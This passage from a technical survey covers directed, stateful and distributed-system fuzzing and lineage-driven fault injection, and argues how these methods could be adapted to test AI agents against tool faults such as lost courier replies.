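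Undirected LibAFL did best overall. The rebuilt AFLGo was significantly faster on one bug and significantly slower on six, though on three of those six both fuzzers found the bug so quickly that a few extra seconds of compiling decided the result. Heavier analysis took much longer. Hawkeye's version took two hours to build OpenSSL, against 14 seconds for LibAFL, and Beacon took at least 35 hours when it could build OpenSSL at all. For one bug in the database SQLite, undirected fuzzing took three minutes and Hawkeye's version took 2.2 hours, nearly all of it compiling.

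There were exceptions. LibAFL found one bug in a PDF library in only half of its runs, with a median time of 20 hours, while DAFL's version found it in every run, with a median of 14 minutes including the build. The choice of bugs may also have favoured LibAFL, because Geretto and colleagues kept only those that LibAFL had reached in a preliminary seven-day campaign. They argue that an undirected fuzzer, given enough time, can reach everything a directed one can, but a week may not be enough for every bug. Even so, being faster than AFLGo is weak evidence that a tool is faster than a current undirected fuzzer, and newer tools such as *AFLGopher* (2025) still use AFLGo as a baseline.

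The result depends partly on how long each run takes. Geretto and colleagues explain that guidance that needs a lot of computation looks better on a slow fuzzer, where it takes up a smaller share of each run. An agent run takes minutes, so the time spent computing a distance hardly matters, but a misleading distance would still harm the search. On one bug in an audio library, the rebuilt AFLGo took 2.5 hours instead of 25 minutes with the same build time, and the team thinks its distance misdirected the fuzzer.

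### A harmful outcome as the target for an agent

For an agent, the target could be a harmful outcome instead of a line of code. In the replacement task, one such outcome is sending two parcels to the same customer, which can happen if courier P stores a booking but its reply gets lost, and the agent books again. The scheme that follows is a design argument and has not been tested.

Its first difficulty is the lack of a reliable graph. In the small program above, the compiler can determine that P never runs before B. A language model can call any of its tools at any turn, so in a graph of possible calls every tool is one step from every other, and the distances are useless. A graph of the calls in recorded runs is more informative but incomplete, since the switch to courier Q may not appear until a fault causes it. *When Control Flows Deviate* addresses a milder form of this problem, in commercial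 programs without source code, where the graphs contain errors, by estimating how likely the doubtful edges are to matter. A tester could estimate how often one call follows another in an agent's runs, but a few hundred runs would give only rough figures.

Beacon's guarantee also doesn't hold, because no analysis can prove that a model won't book again later in the run. Facts about the environment can sometimes replace that guarantee. For instance, the harness can safely end the run if the agent has used up its allowance of tool calls.

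A staged list of preconditions can do much of the work of the graph. Working backward from the double shipment, the tester might write:

1. A courier has stored a booking for the part.
2. The agent has no confirmation of that booking.
3. The agent sends another booking request.
4. A courier stores the second booking as well.

The distance is the number of stages that a run has not reached, in order.

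| What happens in the run | Distance |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 |
| O times out, and the agent gets the address from C | 3 |
| P refuses the booking, and the agent books Q | 3 |
| P's reply is lost, and the agent finds the stored booking by looking it up | 2 |
| P's reply is lost, and the agent books P again, but P recognises the duplicate | 1 |
| P's reply is lost, and the agent books Q | 0 |

The third run and the last run contain the same two booking requests, but two parcels ship only in the last. The harness therefore has to read the couriers' records as well as the trajectory. Counting the stages reached also avoids the bias that Hawkeye corrected, since extra harmless calls don't change the score. Some directed fuzzers already follow sequences of this kind. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) lists several that look for use-after-free bugs, in which a program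 releases memory and then uses it, so the order of events matters.

Directing the search helps most when the harm needs two faults. Suppose the agent always looks up existing bookings before it books again. A duplicate booking then requires both a lost reply from P and stale data from the lookup. With the lookup as a fifth tool and four kinds of fault, there are 20 single faults and 160 pairs on different tools. If only one pair works, trying pairs in random order takes about 80 attempts on average. A directed search that tries single faults first finds the lost reply after about ten attempts, because that fault lowers the distance to 2. It then needs about eight more to find the second fault among the 16 on other tools. A coverage-guided search would also save the lost reply, because it leads to a new call, the lookup. But it would save the timeout at O for the same reason and would not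 favor either.

These figures assume an agent that reacts the same way every time. Real agents vary, so a schedule's distance has to be averaged over several runs. AFLGo can also raise or lower the number of runs by a factor of up to 32, which is too wide a range for a small search. If a saved schedule normally gets four runs, dividing by 32 rounds down to zero, and the search would abandon every schedule that starts badly.

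It needs to keep some of them, because the list may be wrong. An agent could receive P's confirmation, lose track of it during a long run and book again, which ships two parcels without meeting stage 2. The verifier must therefore check the final outcome regardless of the distance.

A tester can write the list without knowing which faults break the agent. Stage 2 specifies only that the agent has no confirmation, which could result from a lost reply, a reply cut off before the booking number, or a timeout after P has stored the booking. The search still has to find out which of these this agent mishandles. If the list named the faults, injecting them directly would take less work.

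## Fuzzing systems that remember earlier messages

AFL works best on programs that read one file, process it and exit. A network server keeps running and remembers what each client has already sent. In FTP, a protocol for transferring files, the client logs in by sending USER with a name and PASS with a password. The server answers MKD, the command to create a directory, with code 257 (created) if the client has logged in and 530 (not logged in) otherwise. The server's state is what it remembers at a given moment, and the same message can run different code in different states.

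If a server requires a login, a fuzzer that sends single messages tests only what the server does for clients that haven't logged in. Testers can join several messages into one file and let AFL mutate that, but AFL doesn't know where one message ends and the next begins. It mutates the login as much as the message after it, and a change that breaks the login makes the server reject everything that follows.

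Code coverage can also miss the order of messages. In the web server H2O, the code that processes a request's body runs only if a valid header came first. Suppose a fuzzer sends a body and then a header. H2O runs the handlers for both but rejects the body. If the fuzzer later sends the header first, and H2O rejects the body for some other reason, the run covers the same branches as before. H2O calls its handlers from a loop, so the new order adds no edge from one handler to the other. A fuzzer guided by coverage alone would discard the second input, although it is much closer to reaching the body-processing code.

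### States from reply codes

*AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) introduced the first fuzzer that tracks both the code a server runs and the states it reaches. AFLNet splits recorded traffic between a real client and the server into messages and sends them one at a time. It treats the status code in each reply as the server's state. It uses these status codes to build a state machine, a graph with a node for each status code and an edge for each change from one to the next. The graph grows as fuzzing continues.

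AFLNet then chooses a state to work on. It favors states that few of its generated sequences have reached, and states that led to new coverage when it chose them before. Next it picks a saved sequence that reaches the state and divides it into three parts. The prefix M₁ brings the server to the state, M₂ contains the messages that leave it there, and M₃ is the rest. The new sequence is

⟨M₁, mutate(M₂), M₃⟩.

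AFLNet changes M₂ by replacing, inserting, duplicating or deleting whole messages and by applying AFL's edits to their bytes. It sends M₃ unchanged because a mutation's effect may appear only in a later reply. It saves the sequence if the replies contain a new state or transition, or if the server runs a new branch.

For example, suppose AFLNet chooses state 331, in which an FTP server is waiting for a password. M₁ is "USER foo", M₂ is "PASS foo", and M₃ creates a directory, does some other work and quits. If the mutation changes the password to "bar", the server answers 530 to that message and to each command in M₃ until the client quits. The graph gains a node for 530, an edge from 331 to 530 and a loop at 530, so AFLNet saves the sequence.

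Pham and colleagues ran AFLNet 20 times for 24 hours on each of two servers. They compared it with AFLnwe, a version of AFL that can send inputs over a network, and BooFuzz, which generates messages from a hand-written model of the protocol. On the FTP server LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches than AFLnwe and 58% more than BooFuzz. On the video-streaming server Live555, it covered 64% more than BooFuzz but about the same as AFLnwe, probably because Live555 needs shorter sequences and has few states other than errors. AFLNet found four vulnerabilities, AFLnwe three of them and BooFuzz none. The vulnerability that only AFLNet found depends on an unusual setup message that takes Live555 straight from its initial state to playing. The protocol's specification doesn't include this transition, so a model written from it wouldn't either.

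These comparisons don't separate the effect of the state signal from that of AFLNet's message handling. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested them separately by switching parts of the fuzzer on and off on 12 servers, with ten 24-hour runs each. Adding state feedback to code feedback greatly increased the number of state transitions found but raised branch coverage by only 0.01% on average. Coverage rose substantially on one server, by 1.4%, and fell substantially on LightFTP and the remote-login server OpenSSH. This suggests that most of the original gain on LightFTP came from treating the input as a sequence of messages.

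State feedback alone did improve coverage on six of the 12 servers, compared with no feedback at all. The servers that didn't benefit generally had fewer states, such as a medical-imaging server with only three. Fuzzing without code feedback is the closer case for agents, because a language model runs much the same code whatever text it reads, so its code coverage provides little information.

### States from inside the program

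Reply codes are a rough guide to state. *APFuzz* (2026) points out that HTTP and FTP both use code 200 to acknowledge many different requests. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has no such codes.

*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) presents SGFuzz, a fuzzer that reads the state from the program's own variables. The team examined the 50 most widely used open-source protocol implementations, and all of them stored their state in variables set to named constants. H2O, for instance, has eight constants for the stages of a request, from "idle" to "end of stream". SGFuzz finds every variable that the programmer has limited to a list of named values and records each assignment to it.

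SGFuzz merges the recorded sequences into a state transition tree. The root is the start of a run, each node is an assigned value, and each path from the root is a distinct sequence of values. SGFuzz keeps any input that adds a node. In the H2O example, sending the header first sets the state to "receiving body", which adds a node, so SGFuzz keeps the input that a coverage-guided fuzzer would discard.

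SGFuzz extends libFuzzer, and its power schedule adjusts the effort e′ that libFuzzer would give an input:

e = min( e′ · (1 + r) · m/k, 10e′ ).

r is the share of nodes on the input's path that have been visited less often than average, m is the number of mutated copies so far, and k is the number of those copies that took the same path as the original. If r is 0.4 and 25 of 100 copies took the same path, the input gets 1.4 × 4 = 5.6 times the usual effort. Valid sessions tend to have a high m/k because almost any change to one sends the server into its error handling, so few copies take the original path.

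In 20 campaigns of 23 hours on each of eight programs, SGFuzz exercised about 34 times as many state sequences as libFuzzer on average. But SGFuzz is built to collect state sequences, so branches and bugs are a fairer test. SGFuzz covered 2.2% more branches and reached libFuzzer's final coverage 2.3 times faster. Of seven known bugs that depend on state, both fuzzers found four, and SGFuzz found those about twice as fast. SGFuzz also found another of the seven, in OpenSSL, in 10 of 20 campaigns, while libFuzzer never found it.

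The paper also reports that SGFuzz exposed such bugs 155 times faster than AFLNet. That figure comes from a single bug in Live555, which AFLNet took 7.78 hours to expose and SGFuzz took 0.05 hours. LibFuzzer, which has no state feedback, was just as fast as SGFuzz, so SGFuzz's advantage over AFLNet comes from running inputs faster.

SGFuzz found 12 new bugs, 10 of which depended on state. To trigger one in Live555, a client must set up a video, play it, then set it up and play it again. The server doesn't properly reset its count of the bytes it read the first time, so it misreads the file's header on the second attempt and stops with an error.

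A state signal can also be too detailed. The media program GStreamer has a variable that holds a confidence score from 1 to 100 for its identification of a file's type. SGFuzz devoted so much effort to this variable's values that it covered 2.5% fewer branches than libFuzzer. Without the variable, SGFuzz reached about the same coverage in 12 hours as libFuzzer did in 23.

*StateAFL* (Natella, 2021) infers the server's state from memory, without relying on reply codes or named variables. It adds code that tracks which areas of memory the server keeps for the whole session, because these must hold any record of earlier messages. After each exchange of messages, it copies those areas and turns them into a hash, a short code that stands for the data. Ordinary hashes change completely when one bit changes, so a harmless difference in a memory address would look like a new state. StateAFL instead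 uses a hash that gives similar codes for similar data, and it counts two codes as one state if their distance is below a threshold.

StateAFL sets the threshold by running each starting input four times and comparing the last three runs with the first. The runs should pass through the same states, so any distance between matching steps is noise, and the threshold is the 90th percentile of these distances. If new states then appear for five inputs in a row, StateAFL raises the threshold. Natella reports that on a benchmark of 13 servers, its coverage and bug detection were comparable to or better than earlier fuzzers', with no adjustment for each protocol. ChatAFL, a later tool, instead uses a language model to infer states from the messages.

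### Snapshots instead of long prefixes

AFLNet has to resend all the messages that lead to a late state every time it tests a mutation there. It also has to start the server, wait between messages and run a script that undoes changes to files and databases. It averages about 20 runs a second, compared with about 1,470 for AFL on libjpeg-turbo.

*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this work by running the server in a virtual machine and saving the machine's whole state. It takes a first snapshot just before the server reads any test input. After each test it restores only the memory that the test changed, so a slow start-up doesn't slow down later tests. It can also take a second, incremental snapshot partway through a sequence and try many endings from there. Testing 100 versions of the last five messages in a 50-message session takes 5,000 messages if the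 fuzzer replays the whole session each time, but 45 + 500 = 545 with a snapshot after message 45.

Nyx-Net ran up to 300 times as many tests as AFLNet in the same time and reached up to 70% more coverage. Part of the gain comes from simulating the network connection, which is faster than sending real traffic. In the game Super Mario Bros., where reaching a late obstacle requires replaying every move before it, Nyx-Net solved most levels 10 to 30 times faster than an earlier fuzzer.

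Restoring a clean state also hides some bugs. SGFuzz deliberately lets changes to memory and files build up across sessions, and three of the 12 new bugs it found appeared only because of that build-up.

### Tool replies as messages

A run of an agent resembles a protocol session. None of these fuzzing papers tested agents, so what follows is an argument by analogy.

| Fuzzing a server | Testing an agent |
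|---|---|
| Server | Agent |
| Client's message | Tool's reply |
| Recorded session | Trajectory of a clean run |
| Prefix M₁ | Trajectory up to the fault |
| Mutated message | Reply with a fault |
| Reply code | No direct counterpart |

The comparison is strongest on its main point, that a fault matters only in certain states. In the replacement task, stale data in the customer database C is harmless when the orders service O answers, because the agent never queries C. If O times out, the agent queries C, and the stale data causes the part to go to an old address. A harness that copied AFLNet would detect the new call to C, keep the timeout at O as part of the prefix, and try faults on C's reply next.

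However, AFLNet acts as the client and decides what to send next, whereas an agent decides which tool to call and the harness can only replace or withhold the reply. The harness has no natural way to insert an extra reply. It also can't replay a recorded M₃, because after a fault the agent may make tool calls that the recording doesn't cover, so the harness needs working tools for the rest of the run.

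A harness also can't rely on repeating the prefix to reach the same state. AFLNet assumes that the same messages always lead to the same states. If an agent has a 0.9 probability of repeating its earlier call at each of ten steps, it repeats the whole prefix only about 35% of the time.

Snapshots help more with agents than with servers. In a simple agent, the model's memory is the text it reads at each turn, so the harness can easily save that text together with the tools' data. This works for a simulated courier, but a harness can't undo a booking with a real one. If a run has 20 calls of equal length and the fault comes after call 15, the harness can run the first 15 calls once and repeat the rest 14 times from a snapshot. At Iannillo and colleagues' 2.6 minutes per full run, this takes about 11 minutes, compared with 36 for 14 full runs. The tester can also continue from the same snapshot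 without the fault, so that differences in the first 15 calls don't affect the comparison. The runs still vary after the snapshot, and the result applies only to that one prefix, which the agent may rarely produce on its own.

Recognising the agent's state is harder. The codes in a tool's reply come from the tool or the harness, so they describe the fault, not how the agent interpreted it. The name of the next tool called is a rough substitute, but it has the same weakness as code 200, since an agent may call C because O failed or only to double-check an address. Choosing better signals from agent states is a separate problem.

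StateAFL's method would treat almost every agent run as new, because an agent's text keeps growing, while a server frees most of its temporary data after each exchange. A similarity threshold could merge runs that differ only in wording, but it could also merge opposite states, since "the courier confirmed the booking" and "the courier has not confirmed the booking" are nearly the same text. Calibrating on repeated clean runs would still show how much the agent varies without any fault, but if that variation is larger than the change a fault causes, the threshold will hide the fault's effect.

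The tools' own records are easier to read. An order marked "pending" or "shipped" is a named value, much like H2O's constants, and a harness that controls the tools can log each change to it. The log would show that a courier had stored two bookings, but not whether the agent had any record of the first.

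## Fuzzing distributed systems with crashes and network faults

A distributed system, such as a database that keeps copies of its data on five machines, is a group of computers, called nodes, that cooperate over a network. Some of its bugs appear only when a node crashes or the network splits at a particular moment. To find them, a tester can keep the clients' requests the same and vary the fault schedule. This makes the approach a closer model for testing agents than file or protocol fuzzing, which changes the input itself.

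The simplest tools choose faults at random. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers in the company's live service to test whether the service keeps running. Jepsen, Kyle Kingsbury's framework for testing databases, starts a real cluster and sends it a steady stream of requests while a process called the nemesis crashes nodes or cuts network links. Jepsen then checks the recorded replies for violations, such as the loss of a confirmed write. Testers can write their own fault schedules, but Jepsen doesn't use the system's reaction to one fault to choose the next.

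### Enumerating faults and grouping their effects

*FATE and DESTINI* (Gunawi, Do and colleagues, 2011) describes FATE, a tool that enumerates faults instead of choosing them at random. FATE injects faults at I/O points, where a program uses a disk or sends a message. It labels each possible fault with the line of code, the calls that led there, the node, the type of message and the kind of fault, such as a crash, a disk error or a network partition. FATE uses these labels to track which faults it has tried and to work through combinations of faults.

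The team tested FATE mainly on HDFS, a file system that stores copies of each block of data on several machines. Trying more than 40,000 combinations of up to three faults took 80 hours, and much of that effort was redundant. FATE ran a file-append operation 1,199 times, with two crashes in each run. Of these runs, 116 failed, all because of the same three bugs.

To avoid such repetition, FATE first injects each fault on its own and records the I/O points that appear afterwards, until the system settles. It then groups the faults that lead to the same I/O points and adds a second fault to only one member of each group. Suppose faults A and B each lead to I/O point E, while C and D each lead to E and F. Grouping cuts the number of two-fault runs from six (AE, BE, CE, DE, CF and DF) to three (AE, CE and CF).

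Grouping and a similar shortcut for code that runs on several nodes cut the 1,199 runs to 112, which still exposed all three bugs. Across two operations, with two or three faults per run, testing time fell from 26 hours to 2.5, and the shorter testing found the same bugs. The three-fault runs found no bugs that the two-fault runs had missed. The method could still miss bugs, because two faults can trigger the same recovery steps but leave the system in different states.

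In the replacement task, a timeout and an error reply at O would both send the agent to C, so a harness that copied FATE would test faults at C after only one of the two. Stale data from O probably wouldn't change any later call, so the harness would group it with harmless faults. It would still check the run with stale data alone, but it might never combine stale data with another fault.

DESTINI, the other half of the framework, is the oracle. Its 74 checks, each about five lines in a logic language, take the injected faults into account. For example, HDFS should spread copies of a block across at least two racks of machines. If the network has cut off all but one rack, HDFS may keep every copy there, but it should spread them out again once the network recovers. HDFS failed to do this, and DESTINI caught the bug by checking after recovery had finished. The framework found 16 new bugs in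 HDFS, and the developers confirmed all of them.

### Learning which fault to inject next

FATE uses feedback to skip similar combinations of faults, while Mallory uses it to choose each fault during the run. Mallory, presented in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Meng, Roychoudhury and colleagues, 2023), extends Jepsen and injects the same kinds of faults. The team first tried AFL's edge coverage as the feedback signal, but coverage soon stopped growing because a distributed system handles almost every request with the same code, and runs differ mainly in the order of events.

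Mallory therefore records network packets, client requests and replies, and when a node enters certain parts of the code. A tester has to mark those parts by hand. The team marked 103 to 157 places in each system, which took about 20 minutes per system.

Next, Mallory combines the records from all nodes into a timeline. Clocks on different machines don't agree exactly, so Mallory orders events across nodes using messages, since a node must send a message before another can receive it. No two runs produce the same timeline, so a fuzzer that compared whole timelines would treat every run as new. Mallory therefore keeps only the pairs of event types that occurred in a given order on each node, such as a commit before a rollback. A node that alternates between the two a hundred times produces the same pairs as one that does so twice.

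Even these sets vary between fault-free runs, so Mallory merges similar ones into a single state, much as StateAFL does with copies of memory. Mallory sets its similarity threshold so that 90% of what it observes in fault-free runs counts as one state.

To choose faults, Mallory uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for each state, a column for each kind of fault, and a score Q in each cell, starting at 0. When fault a in state s leads to state s′, Mallory updates the score:

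Q(s,a) ← 0.9 Q(s,a) + 0.1 (R + 0.6 max Q(s′,a′)).

The reward R is 0 if s′ is new and −1 if it has appeared before. The last term is the best score available in s′, so a fault that leads to a familiar state is penalized less if that state still has high-scoring faults. Mallory picks each fault with a probability proportional to e^Q.

If crashing a node in some state leads ten times to familiar states that each have an untried fault, the crash's score falls to −(1 − 0.9¹⁰) = −0.65, which makes it about half as likely to be chosen as an untried fault. No score can fall below −1 / (1 − 0.6) = −2.5, so even the lowest-scoring fault is about a twelfth as likely to be chosen as an untried one. Keeping every fault possible suits a system in which a fault's effect can depend on its timing.

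However, Mallory learns slowly. It injects 12 faults per schedule, 2.5 seconds apart, then takes 5 seconds to reset. In 24 hours it can run about 2,470 schedules with nearly 30,000 faults. At 2.6 minutes per run, the same number of schedules would take an agent four and a half days. A campaign of a few hundred runs would visit most cells of the table only a few times, if at all.

Mallory's other change would help with agents. AFL judges an input after the whole run, but Mallory updates its scores after each fault, so it can tell which of the 12 faults led to something new. The system keeps running during these updates, and in about 8% of cases the feedback arrived too late for the next choice. An agent, however, waits for each tool's reply, so a harness can finish updating the scores before sending that reply.

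### How Mallory compared with Jepsen

The team ran both tools ten times for 24 hours on six widely used systems, including MongoDB and Redis. Mallory reached 54% more distinct states on average. As with SGFuzz, though, comparing the bugs each tool found is a fairer test than comparing the states it reached.

Of 16 known bugs, Mallory found 14 and Jepsen found nine. Both tools missed the two bugs that required disk faults, which the experiments did not include. Mallory took 6.13 hours on average to find a bug and Jepsen took 11.45, counting each miss as 24 hours. On the nine bugs that both found, Mallory took 0.85 hours on average and Jepsen 1.69. Nearly all of that difference came from a few harder bugs, and Mallory was no faster on four easy ones that both tools found within 20 minutes.

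Mallory took 8.68 hours on average to find a bug that Jepsen never found in Dqlite, a distributed version of the database SQLite. The bug can appear when a tester removes a server from the cluster, splits the network and crashes the leading node. If another node has just deleted old log entries, it later looks for one of them and stops with an error. Learning helps here because a network split soon after a removal leads to new states, whereas repeated removals soon stop doing so.

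Mallory also found 22 new bugs, and developers confirmed 18 of them. Jepsen found only four of the 22, but this comparison favours Mallory because the systems' developers already used Jepsen and had probably fixed most of the bugs it could easily find.

*Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024) got similar results with a different signal. Its tool, ModelFuzz, maps each run onto the states of an abstract model of the system. ModelFuzz covered somewhat more of these states than Mallory did, but this was ModelFuzz's own measure, and the comparison left out some of the systems because Mallory needs manual marking.

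### Code coverage and program states

Some tools still use code coverage. CrashFuzz, introduced in *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023), uses it to guide a search over when nodes crash and reboot. Coverage may work better here than it did for Mallory, because ordinary requests don't run crash-recovery code, so new branches in that code are a sign of new recovery behaviour. CrashFuzz found four new bugs and one known bug in HDFS, the coordination service ZooKeeper and the database HBase, and Gao and colleagues report that it found more bugs than other fault-injection tools. *FaultFuzz* (Feng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) adds information about I/O to code coverage and also found five bugs in these three systems. These totals are so small that one or two lucky finds could change how the tools rank.

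Legolas, a fault-injection tool from 2024, analyses a system's code to find variables that track what a component is doing. It groups the moments when a fault could occur by the values of those variables, which represent the program's state, and spreads its faults across the groups. This keeps a state that lasts for thousands of requests from taking up most of the runs, as it would if the tool picked requests at random.

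### Finding the fault behind a known failure

Sometimes a tester already has a failure and needs to find the fault that caused it. *Efficient Reproduction of Fault-Induced Failures in Distributed Systems with Feedback-Driven Fault Injection* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Anduril, a tool built for this purpose. It requires the system's code, the log from the failed run, a test that exercises the affected feature, and an oracle that detects the failure.

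Anduril first runs the test without faults and finds the log messages that appear only in the failed run. By analysing the code, it then builds a graph that connects these messages to the places where an error could have led to them. It ranks each place i by

Fᵢ = minₖ (Lᵢₖ + Iₖ),

where Lᵢₖ is the distance in the graph from place i to message k, and Iₖ is the number of unsuccessful attempts in which message k appeared. Anduril tries the lowest score first. Suppose several places lie two steps from a timeout message, and another place lies four steps from a message about a broken connection. Anduril starts with the places near the timeout. If three attempts produce the timeout message but not the failure, the scores of those places rise to 5, and the place near the other message goes next with a score of 4. Producing the timeout evidently isn't enough, so Anduril shifts its effort to the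 missing message.

A place in the code may run many times during a test, and a fault there may trigger the failure only once or twice. Anduril first tries the moments closest to the chosen message, counted in log messages. In one HBase failure, the responsible place ran more than 1,000 times during the test, and injecting the fault reproduced the failure at only two of those moments. The place initially ranked below 130th, but Anduril reproduced the failure on its 18th attempt. Developers had needed 19 days to find the cause.

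Anduril reproduced all 22 failures, with a median of 11 attempts and 8 minutes. FATE reproduced three, and CrashTuner, another fault-injection tool, reproduced four, but both were designed to find new bugs. Comparing versions of Anduril is a better way to judge the effect of feedback. A version that ranked places by distance alone and tried only the first three moments at each reproduced nine failures. Adding feedback from log messages raised the total to 12, and the full version, which also ranks the moments, reached 22. Choosing the right moment therefore contributed more than learning from unsuccessful attempts. The task may also have been easier than in practice, because when a bug report had no log, the team made one by reproducing the failure from its known cause.

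Anduril injects one fault per run. To see how often one fault is enough to cause a failure, Pan and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen failures from five systems. External faults triggered 41 of them, and 39 of those needed only one fault. This supports testing agents with single faults first, but reported failures may underrepresent rare combinations of faults. Five of the bugs FATE found needed several faults, and one Mallory found needed at least three in sequence.

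Anduril also can't handle delays or silent error codes, because it injects only faults that the program reports as exceptions. A tester who adapted it to agents could start from a customer's complaint and the trajectory of the failed run. They would need another way to reproduce faults such as a courier confirming a booking without storing it.

### Graph edges as coverage

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADA-ST, a method for choosing fault-injection tests in data centres that train AI models. It represents the hardware, firmware, management software and repair systems as a graph, in which an edge means that a fault in one part can spread to another. It scores each possible test by how often similar faults have occurred, how many parts they could reach and how many untested edges the test would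 cover.

ADA-ST covered every edge in 10, 12 and 9 tests on graphs of three platforms with 34, 29 and 20 edges, respectively. Existing test plans covered 20–25% of the edges, but they checked parts one at a time, so almost any test that crosses layers would improve on them. Choosing at random from ADA-ST's own list of tests took a median of 14 tests on the second platform and 11 on the third, so the scoring saved two tests on each.

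That small gain comes from a simulation. The team built the first graph from repair tickets, drawing an edge between two parts when their tags appeared together in at least 50 tickets, and used the same tickets to decide which edges a test would cover. But tags can appear together without a fault in one part causing a fault in the other. The reported numbers also contain an error, since one edge has 80,493 supporting tickets and the whole collection has only about 72,550. The argument that every step must cover a new edge fails too, because past frequency and reach make up 70% of the score and can outweigh a lack of new coverage.

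The team ran only four tests on real hardware. All four confirmed the predicted edges, and one also showed that the health checker raised no alarm when a fault made sensors disappear. These tests support parts of the graph, but they don't show that covering edges finds more bugs than choosing tests at random.

### What the signals cost and gain

| Signal | Tool | Cost | Noise or blind spot | Measured gain |
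|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/O points after a fault | FATE | Code to intercept I/O | Ignores hidden differences in state | 112 runs instead of 1,199 for the same three bugs |
| Code branches | CrashFuzz | Automatic instrumentation | Stops growing early in ordinary request handling | Five bugs in three systems |
| Event orders | Mallory | About 20 minutes of marking per system | Varies even without faults | 14 of 16 known bugs, compared with Jepsen's nine |
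| Program states | SGFuzz, Legolas | Analysis of the code | Some variables don't reflect progress | SGFuzz covered 2.2% more branches than libFuzzer |
| Log messages | Anduril | Analysis of code and logs | Irrelevant errors and changing order | 12 of 22 failures, compared with nine without feedback |
| Graph edges | ADA-ST | Repair records or design documents | Tags that appear together by chance | 12 simulated tests, compared with 14 at random |

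The Mallory results are the strongest evidence that feedback beats random choice, because Mallory used the same faults as Jepsen and the team counted bugs as well as states. FATE's saving is measured against exhaustive testing, and random sampling might also have found the three bugs, which caused 116 failures in 1,199 runs. At that failure rate, 112 random runs would include about 11 failures, though perhaps not from all three bugs.

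For agents, event orders would be easier to collect than they were for Mallory. Every tool call already passes through the harness, so a tester wouldn't need to annotate code or reconcile the clocks of several machines. As with StateAFL's method, the greater difficulty is how much an agent's behavior varies between clean runs.

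## Lineage-driven fault injection, which reasons back from a success

Lineage-driven fault injection works back from a success, whereas the searches described so far work forward from a fault to its effects. Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) introduced the method in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, along with Molly, a prototype that tests small models of distributed protocols.

The method assumes that fault tolerance is redundancy, so a system survives a fault only if it has another way to reach the right outcome. It therefore starts its search from a good outcome and reasons back from effects to causes. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), who adapted the method for Netflix, describe this in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* as replacing the question "could a bad thing ever happen?" with "how did this good thing happen". Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses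 Away from Failure Testing*, suspect that expert testers already work this way. On their account, a Jepsen expert watches a system succeed, forms a mental model of its redundancy and picks faults that would remove all of it. Molly automates the modeling and the choice of faults.

### From a success to a formula

Alvaro and Andrus's conference slides, *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, use the example of a storage system with two replicas, RepA and RepB. A client's write goes out in two broadcasts, Bcast1 and Bcast2, each of which reaches both replicas. The write is safe if at least one working replica holds it.

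In a clean run, both replicas end up with the write. The method then works backward to find why the write is safe. RepA's copy is one reason and RepB's copy is another. Each replica has its copy because Bcast1 arrived, and also because Bcast2 arrived. These reasons form a lineage graph, with the outcome at the top and an edge from each fact to the facts it came from.

The graph contains four separate supports, each of which is enough to make the write safe. They are RepA with Bcast1, RepA with Bcast2, RepB with Bcast1, and RepB with Bcast2. Disabling either part of a support breaks it, and the write is lost only if all four break. If a variable is true when a fault disables that part, the condition for losing the write is

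(RepA ∨ Bcast1) ∧ (RepA ∨ Bcast2) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast1) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast2),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is called a clause.

To solve the formula by hand, suppose first that RepA keeps working. The first two clauses then require both broadcasts to fail, and that satisfies the other two clauses as well. This gives the solution {Bcast1, Bcast2}. If RepA is down, the first two clauses already hold, and the other two require either RepB or both broadcasts to be down as well. The smallest new solution is {RepA, RepB}. The formula therefore simplifies to

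(RepA ∧ RepB) ∨ (Bcast1 ∧ Bcast2).

Seven of the 16 possible fault sets satisfy it, and each contains at least one of the two pairs. The other nine leave a support intact, so there is no reason to run them. For example, disabling RepA and Bcast1 still lets Bcast2 deliver the write to RepB.

### Testing a hypothesis and solving again

Each solution is a fault hypothesis, a set of faults that would disable every known way of reaching the outcome. The hypothesis may be wrong because the system may have a fallback path that the clean run did not use, so the tester replays the same request with those faults injected.

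Suppose the harness drops Bcast1 and Bcast2. If the system tells the client that the write succeeded and neither replica holds it, the search has found a counterexample, a set of faults that causes a failure. But the client might notice that no acknowledgement has come back and send a third broadcast, Bcast3, which reaches both replicas. The new run then adds two supports, and the formula gains two clauses:

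(RepA ∨ Bcast3) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast3).

The condition becomes

(RepA ∧ RepB) ∨ (Bcast1 ∧ Bcast2 ∧ Bcast3),

and the smallest solutions are {RepA, RepB} and {Bcast1, Bcast2, Bcast3}. The old hypothesis {Bcast1, Bcast2} is no longer a solution. This always happens when a run succeeds despite its faults. The new support can't include any part that the harness disabled, so the new clause is false for that hypothesis. Each experiment therefore either finds a bug or shrinks the space that remains.

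The new solutions depend on what happens in the run. If Bcast3 had reached only RepB, the formula would have gained the single clause (RepB ∨ Bcast3). The set {Bcast1, Bcast2, RepB} would then be a solution, along with the two above, because RepB would hold the only copy of the write.

The search needs limits, since a tester who may drop every message can break any system. Suppose the tester may crash at most one replica and may drop only the first two broadcasts. These limits allow 12 fault sets, including the empty one, from three choices for the replicas times four for the broadcasts. If Bcast3 reaches both replicas, neither remaining solution is allowed, and the search ends after two runs. If it reaches only RepB, {Bcast1, Bcast2, RepB} is allowed, so the search has to run it.

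### How Molly records lineage

Molly tests programs written in Dedalus, a language of rules that derive new facts from existing ones. For example, a broadcast protocol might have a rule that if node X has a record and can reach node Y, then Y has the record one round later. For each rule, Molly adds a second rule that stores the facts the first one used. After a run, it can trace how the program derived any fact, back to the start.

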